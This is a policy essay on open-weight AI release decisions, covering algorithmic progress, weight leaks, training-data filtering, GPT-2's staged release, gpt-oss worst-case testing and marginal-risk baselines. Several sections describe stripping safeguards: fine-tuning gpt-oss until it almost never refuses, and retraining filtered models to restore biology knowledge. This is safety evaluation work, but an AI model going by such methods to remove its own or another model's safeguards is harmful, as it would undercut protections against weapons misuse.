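Anthropic's figures suggest that better training methods can improve an existing model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Most of the difference presumably came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Someone with the weights of the first model and the methods behind the third might have got much of the improvement without training a new model from scratch.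 The comparison is rough, because Anthropic did not run all the tests under the same conditions.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months and cost roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is well within reach of a state or a large company, but far beyond an amateur's means.

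*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so that models that never took the same tests can be compared. It estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability about sixfold a year. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), found a reduction of nearly threefold a year between 2012 and 2023.

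If training methods become six times as efficient each year, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs six times as much computing power to match its rivals. A developer six months behind needs about 2.4 times as much, and one three months behind needs about 1.6 times as much. By this estimate, a developer that is a year behind could gain more from stealing a rival's current methods than from doubling or tripling its supply of chips.

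Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many training methods help a lot in large runs and very little in small ones. In his invented example, a technique saves only about 10% in a small run but quadruples efficiency in a run 100,000 times larger. A thief with few chips would gain much less from such a technique than its owner did.

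A recipe also goes out of date at the same rate as everyone else's, and the thief has to keep improving it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Under this formula, a laboratory with as many good researchers as its rival but a tenth of the computing power would progress at about 35% of the rival's pace. It would start level with the rival after the theft and then fall behind again, unless it kept stealing.

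Kaplan's figure has led some people to worry that fewer chips will be enough to build a leading model. On the LessWrong forum, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that some proposals for international agreements would let companies publish their methods because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. Those proposals are less safe if leading models need less computing power than outsiders had assumed. Another user replied that the figure covers only "most" of the Claude models, so the strongest may have needed more. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource."

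Companies think their methods are worth guarding. When the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers." One drawback of this kind of secrecy is that readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

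After a weights leak, the training recipe is most worth guarding from developers who have the chips to use it. Linwei Ding, who took Google's files but lacked such resources, never built anything with the files. An amateur who has downloaded a model can't use most of the recipe either, but could use the methods that improve a finished model with little computing power, so those deserve the same care as the rest.

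### How far behind open-weight models are

Keeping a training recipe secret is a much weaker safeguard once people can download an equally capable model. Estimates of how long that takes depend on how it is measured. The usual method is to count the months between a private model first reaching a certain score and an open-weight model matching it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cited studies from 2024 that put the lag at six to twelve months. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI put it at about three months on average, using its own capabilities index, which grew out of Ho's work. The index, described in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. The two estimates differ partly because they use different tests, so they don't prove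 that the lag shrank.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on July 16, 2026, is a recent example of how small the lag can be. Moonshot, quoted by CyberScoop, said K3 "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beat the other models in its tests. Six days after the launch, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Fable to develop K3, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). The September advisory repeated the accusation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that China's commerce ministry rejected it and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

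Moonshot published the weights soon after the launch. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* (2026) gives their size as 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.5 terabytes, or a little more than 4 bits per weight. Holding them takes 19 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, although some developers reported running K3 on clusters of consumer graphics cards. The license requires large companies that sell access to the model to make a separate deal with Moonshot, but criminals can ignore it, as they can with LLaMA's.

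The lag may be longer than these comparisons suggest, because they leave out the months when private developers use their models internally before releasing them. A student model that has imitated its teacher's strengths on familiar tasks may also do worse on unfamiliar ones, as the Berkeley imitators did. But an attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack.

### What a few months are worth

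How much a delay helps depends on whether defenders use it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a new private model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers will get an equally good model when the delay ends. Suppose also that once defenders start working with the private model, they fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month.

After *t* months of work, 1,000 × 0.8ᵗ flaws remain. The last column of the table shows the total flaw-months after the attackers get their model, where one flaw-month is one flaw left open to attack for one month. This total assumes that defenders keep fixing flaws at the same rate.

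| Situation | Flaws left when attackers get the model | Total exposure in flaw-months |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Three months, all used | 512 | 2,560 |
| Six months, all used | 262 | 1,311 |
| Six months, with work only in the last two | 640 | 3,200 |
| Six months, unused | 1,000 | 5,000 |

If defenders use all six months, they prevent about three quarters of the exposure. If they do nothing until attackers have the model, they face the same exposure as with no delay, half a year later. If they waste four of the months, they lose more than half of the benefit. Three months of steady work prevents more exposure than six months in which the work starts late.

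The table assumes that a fix protects everyone at once. If 30% of computers never install the fixes, the 738 flaws fixed in six months remain open on those machines, and an attacker who looks for them will still find victims. The table also assumes that no one steals the private model. An attacker who steals it on the first day has it before defenders have fixed anything.

Defenders need the private model, or at least its findings, to use the delay. A developer that keeps a model entirely to itself gets the delay in the last row, unless its own staff do the fixing. Giving selected software makers early access helps more, but each additional user is a possible source of a leak, as the unauthorized access to Mythos showed.

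### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Someone misusing LLaMA didn't need Meta's training data, because the weights already contained whatever the model had learned from it. A developer can remove dangerous material from the data before training, so that if the weights leak, they lack that knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the data for one model unfiltered, and for the others they removed material that might help someone make a biological weapon.

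Their filter had two stages. In the first, another model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on risky topics. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in, so more than 90% needed no further checking. In the second stage, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples classified each remaining document as dangerous or not. The process used less than 1% of the computing power of the training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

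The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are related to weapons but harmless to publish. The researchers had trained the unfiltered model until it answered about half of them correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on dangerous topics and no worse on unrelated ones.

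The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted this, because they had to learn the subject for the first time. Safeguards added after training leave the knowledge in the weights, so a few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to undo them.

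That is a real advance, but the attack was still small. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or less than nine hours on one H100. A determined attacker could use far more compute. Choosing and collecting good text would be harder, and a trained biologist could do it much better than an amateur.

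An attacker can also skip the training, because the filtered models could use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of such topics, made this harder. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

Later tests partly support the idea. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that filtering had lowered a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's lead over guessing. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered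 models were as bad at medicine as unfiltered models trained with about 7,000 times less computing power, and filtering had more effect on larger models. Their models were small compared with commercial ones, which can reason about a subject from general principles and may therefore need less text about it.

Filtering also makes a model less useful to honest users, since vaccine researchers need much of the same virology. A developer might train one model without this material for general use and a second model with it for approved laboratories. If the general model's weights leaked, the developer would still have good reason to guard the second model and the collection of removed documents, since the collection would save an attacker the work of finding them.

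## Release decisions that count what is already public: GPT-2 and gpt-oss

A developer that deliberately publishes part of an AI system has to decide whether to withhold the rest, as it would after a leak. The risk of releasing the rest depends on what people can already get elsewhere, so it changes as other developers publish models. OpenAI publicly explained its reasoning for GPT-2 in 2019 and for gpt-oss in 2025.

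### GPT-2's staged release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes OpenAI's concern that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. The company published a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code to run it, but withheld the full weights, the training code and the training data, which came from 8 million web pages.

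OpenAI did not expect withholding the full GPT-2 model to work for long. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many groups could do so at first while people discussed the risks. It then released larger versions in stages.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said about other developers |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Some could reproduce the full model |
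| May | 355 million | Many could already train a model about as good as this one |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a copy of the full model |
| November | 1.5 billion | Others had released larger language models since August |

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained one of the copies in about a week on Google's cloud hardware. He had at least as much computing power as OpenAI and followed its paper as closely as he could, but the paper left out some training details. In an *Addendum* to his announcement, Leahy reported that his model had a perplexity of 44 on one standard test, compared with 19 for GPT-2, and did even worse on two others. He thought it wrote no better than the smallest GPT-2. He believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them, but after talking to other researchers he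 decided not to publish the model.

Two master's students at Brown University, neither of whom had worked on language models before, were more successful. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe adapting the code of a similar public model and rebuilding the training data from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Google donated the computing for the training, worth about $50,000. Their model scored close to GPT-2 on most tests, and they published its weights before OpenAI published GPT-2's. They argued that a great many people could do the same, and that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

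Their version of the data stayed in use longer than the model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month. As with LLaMA, outsiders who wanted the withheld data built a substitute that anyone could use.

### Why OpenAI released the full model

In its November announcement, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but the company had found only discussion of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) added that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate the model from what OpenAI had already published. The researchers also admitted that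 they could not easily observe states and sophisticated criminals.

OpenAI also cited a survey in which people rated how credible the model's writing was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million version 6.72. OpenAI considered this increase small, which made it more willing to release the full model. But it had itself published the 774-million version only three months earlier. The full model's increase over the 355-million version, which scored 6.07, was more than four times as large.

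People who worked on the release still disagree about whether the delay was worthwhile. Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI then, wrote five years later in *Import AI 375* (2024) that the misuses OpenAI had predicted did happen, but mostly with much better models that came out much later and were far easier to use. He suspected that the slow release had encouraged people to make copies to prove OpenAI wrong. He also estimated that the cost of training such a model had fallen from about $100,000 to $500, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets so cheap so quickly.

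That is a good argument against trying to keep a model like GPT-2 secret for five years, but a weaker one against a nine-month delay. If the cost fell at a steady rate, it fell by only about half in nine months. The Brown students succeeded because they had donated computing power and the code for a similar model, not because training had become cheap.

Miles Brundage, another member of the team, defended the caution in 2025, after OpenAI published a post suggesting that it had been excessive. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) quotes his objection that the post would require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted on a concern. The absence of misuse in 2019 doesn't settle whether the caution was excessive. GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much harm, but OpenAI could not be sure of that in February 2019,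 and waiting let it find out before making a release it could not undo.

### Six steps for estimating marginal uplift

OpenAI had weighed all this without an agreed method. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed one. They wanted to know how much an open-weight model adds to a danger that already exists, and divided the question into six steps. One of their examples is a criminal who uses a model to find security flaws in software:

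1. **Identify the threat.** Say who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency need separate estimates.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Hackers already had free programs that search for flaws automatically.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Software makers run the same programs first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and use several layers of protection in case one fails.
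4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open-weight model to automate this work.
5. **Consider how people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can search their own code with the same model.
6. **State the assumptions.** The estimate assumes that defenders will have better tools than attackers and will actually use them.

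They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they concluded the opposite for fake sexual images of real people. Open-weight image models let people without any skill make such images on a laptop, victims had already suffered, and nobody could recall the models. The harm from releasing weights can therefore range from almost none to serious, depending on the kind of misuse.

The team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. It concluded that those six had not shown how much risk open-weight models added, but it did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

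By 2026 the estimate for software flaws needed revising, because an open-weight model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos would make the assumption in the sixth step much harder to justify.

Kapoor and colleagues say their method does not tell a developer whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The result also depends on whether the developer compares an open release with web search, with a hosted version of the same model or with open-weight models already out. The California judges in the DVD case made the last kind of comparison when they asked whether more copies would cause "more or different harm."

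### The US government's version

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, adopted a similar approach in July 2024. President Biden had asked for a report on whether the government should restrict open-weight models. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

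- It is greater when the weights are public than when the developer keeps them private.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It goes beyond the risk from models whose weights are already widely available.

A new model fails the third condition if it helps people write scam emails no better than last year's open-weight models do. NTIA explained that a restriction works best on weights that are not yet public, since nobody can withdraw weights that have already been released. NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits.

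NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and measure how far open-weight models lag behind private ones. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof that a model is too dangerous to release might come only after its release.

Despite the third condition, the report said that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. NTIA used marginal risk to avoid singling out open-weight models unfairly, not to excuse dangerous ones.

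### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before the release. The first was whether attackers could train the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or computer security. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether releasing the larger model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

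Developers had usually tested open-weight models as released, by checking how often they refused dangerous requests. Such tests reveal little about a model that anyone can retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and several million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

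They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. To make it better at biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, including some on spotting errors in laboratory procedures. For computer security, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a private OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse. The table gives the results of their four main biology tests.

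| What the test measured | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems with unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

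SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search.

The training achieved little in computer security. The tuned model scored below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and none of the models could break into a realistic simulated network without hints. Repeated attempts helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many tries when searching public code for flaws, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

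OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the tuned model was below the High capability threshold. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology but would not add much. OpenAI released both gpt-oss models.

### How good the comparison was

The team did not give the rival models the same dangerous training. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, since an attacker could have improved DeepSeek R1 too. Its marginal uplift over the other open-weight models may therefore have been smaller than the tests suggest.

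Other weaknesses could have made the danger look too small. The training data was limited and the tools simple, so a patient attacker might have got more out of the model. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with a version of o3 without refusals, which the public could not get. They used this version to represent the most that someone could obtain by tricking the public one. If o3's safeguards worked well, people could get less from the public version than from an open-weight model with the same scores.

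OpenAI first asked how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms, and judged that it fell below the threshold for concern. The case therefore doesn't show what the company would do with a model above that threshold if equally dangerous ones were already public. OpenAI also couldn't have reversed a mistaken release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2026 people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month.

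### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Tests like these measure a model's answers, not what a person can do with them. Someone with excellent instructions may still contaminate every sample. Hong and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect on people in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and had them attempt laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. Because the groups were assigned at random, any large difference between them was probably due to the AI. The difference in their success rates directly measures the marginal uplift from AI over the internet alone.

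Of the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. That is roughly four people against five, and the difference was not statistically significant. The group with AI did better on most individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

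The trial is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. So few people finished that the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 percentage points in the completion rate to a rise of about 6, which would nearly double it.

The trial also did not test experts, people with more time, or the much stronger models of 2026. It compared people who had AI with people who had none, so it did not measure what one more open-weight model would add. To measure that, researchers would have to give one group the models that are already public and the other group those models plus the new one. The difference would probably be even smaller and harder to detect.

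### Rules that adjust to rivals' releases

Some companies' safety rules have covered the case where a competitor releases something dangerous first. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said the company could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

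Anthropic's earlier policy contained a similar exception. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety's open statement criticized that decision in November, The Next Web reported. The commitments had applied whatever rivals did, so dropping them gave rivals' behaviour more influence over Anthropic's.

The threshold in Meta's 2025 framework depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a public model already made the attack possible, another model that was no better would not uniquely enable it.

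The European Union's code of practice, from July 2025, is voluntary guidance on complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models under the Act from August 2026. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, because they can't monitor use afterwards. The code lets a developer skip some outside testing if its model is at least as safe as a reference model, but the developer must have good grounds to consider the reference model's risks acceptable, so a rival's reckless release would not qualify as a reference.

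OpenAI's conditions are sensible, but the company decides for itself whether it has met them, and it does so under pressure from a competitor's new release. The condition about overall risk is also hard to apply, because a small increase in risk may not look meaningful even when it is one of many.

### The creeping baseline

Suppose 10% of people who attempt some harmful project succeed with the tools already public. Developers agree not to release an open-weight model that would raise this rate by more than 5 percentage points. Six models come out, one after another, and each adds 3 points.

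| Release | Success rate before | Success rate after | Increase over the latest baseline | Increase over the original 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 13% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 13% | 16% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Third | 16% | 19% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth | 19% | 22% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Fifth | 22% | 25% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Sixth | 25% | 28% | 3 points | 18 points |

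Every release passes, and each developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. Yet together the releases raise the number of successes from 100 to 280 per 1,000 attempts.

Wallace and colleagues warned about this in the gpt-oss study and advised developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of releases could gradually make open-weight models dangerous without any obvious jump. OpenAI's use of the credibility survey in 2019 is a mild example, since the company compared the last version of GPT-2 with one it had just released.

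Small steps are also much harder to detect than their total. A trial like Hong's would need about 1,800 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 10% to 13%. It would need only about 70 in each group, slightly fewer than Hong and colleagues had, to detect the whole rise from 10% to 28%. If researchers test each new model only against the last one, they may find no significant effect six times in a row.

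### When developers point to each other

The baseline can also rise before any release if developers count models they expect others to publish. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and publishing either would raise the success rate from 10% to 25%. The first developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the second will publish anyway, so it calculates that its own release adds 20% of 15 points, or 3 points on average, which is within the 5-point limit. The second developer reasons the same way about the first. Both publish, and the success rate rises by 15 points, although each expected to add 3.

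If both had counted only models that were already public, each would have found a 15-point increase and held back. So it matters whether a developer counts what others have released or what it expects them to release. In May 2019, OpenAI listed the likelihood that others would replicate and publish GPT-2 among its reasons for releasing the next version. Counting expected releases was reasonable for a weak model but is risky as a general rule, because developers tend to be confident that a competitor is about to release something equivalent.

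A developer that holds back may be right that a competitor will release a similar model anyway. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to open. The delay still has some value if defenders use the time. A developer's private models can also help raise the public baseline. US officials allege that Moonshot built Kimi K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, a company could cite a model distilled partly from its own as a reason to relax its rules.

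### Whether a stolen copy counts as available

A leak makes the baseline harder to set because very few people may have access to the stolen model. Suppose 10,000 people would misuse a model if they had it, and 50 of them have obtained a stolen copy. Publishing the weights would give access to the other 9,950, so a developer that treats the model as "already out there" ignores 99.5% of the people it should worry about.

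The answer changes if the thieves post the model where anyone can download it, as happened with LLaMA. Once the 10,000 can all find a copy, publishing another adds little for them. If the stolen copy has spread but isn't public, the developer has to estimate how many people have it, how quickly it is spreading and whether the holders have a reason to share it. A state that steals a model to gain an advantage will probably keep it to itself, while criminals may sell it.

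Counting stolen copies as already public can also reward theft, the problem Judge Elfving saw in the DVD case. It encourages leakers and gives the company less reason to pay for good security, because a theft would free the company from its own restrictions.

Ignoring a widely shared copy would avoid that incentive, but it would make the risk estimate wrong and deny honest users a model that criminals already had. A developer can instead count the stolen copy when it estimates the risk, but require an outside review before relaxing its rules because its own model leaked. This would reduce the incentive without removing it, since a leaker could still hope for a favourable decision but no longer count on one. The company would also have to explain how it lost the model.

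### Fixed baselines and cumulative limits

People who favour marginal comparisons can answer most of these objections without giving up the method. The simplest way to stop the baseline from creeping is to keep it constant. If developers measure every model against the original 10%, the second release in the example breaks the 5-point limit because it raises the success rate to 16%.

A cumulative limit is similar but less strict. Developers might agree that all their releases together may add no more than 10 points, which would allow the first three models but not the fourth. But someone has to track the total, and no single company can do this for its competitors. The monitoring that NTIA recommended would be a start, although NTIA did not propose such a limit.

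Both remedies have a serious drawback when one developer ignores them. If a foreign company publishes a model that takes the success rate to 28%, a fixed baseline still bars other developers from releasing an equally capable one. The ban then prevents little harm, and honest users may have to choose between the foreign model and none.

A fixed baseline can also become outdated when the risk falls. If better vaccines or quicker software fixes bring the success rate down from 28% to 12%, the public is safer even though the models are as capable as before. Developers should therefore measure the risk again when defences change, not only when a rival releases something. But they should not automatically treat a drop in risk as room for more dangerous releases, because the public would then lose the benefit of its own defences.

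### The benefits of openness

Every limit on releasing open-weight models has a downside, because these models are useful. Hospitals and banks can run them without sending private data to another company. Researchers can examine them closely without the developer's permission and repeat each other's experiments. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models spread power more widely, since a few companies no longer decide alone what AI may do. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, which let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones.

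These benefits are a good reason not to demand that a release carry no risk. But a developer that considers its rivals' models when estimating the harm from a release should also consider them when estimating the benefits. If an equally good open-weight model is already available, hospitals and researchers can use that one, so a second adds less for them.

But the added benefits and risks of a release don't always shrink together. A model as good as LLaMA with a freer license would have helped law-abiding developers much more than scammers, who could ignore LLaMA's license anyway. A new model may also be cheaper to run, work better in a neglected language or come from a company users trust more, without being any more useful for building a weapon.

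A developer also has options between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model to itself. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, recommends releasing a model in stages and watching how people use it at each one. OpenAI staged GPT-2's release by publishing models of different sizes, and it could not take back any of them. A developer today can instead use the same model throughout, first offering it on its own servers, where it can observe misuse and withdraw access, and publishing the weights later if the results are reassuring. The institute also advises stopping downloads if a published model turns out to be dangerous, since this can slow its spread even though copies remain.

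Hosted access won't reveal everything, because an attacker who wants to retrain the model may wait for the weights. The developer would still need to test the worst case itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.
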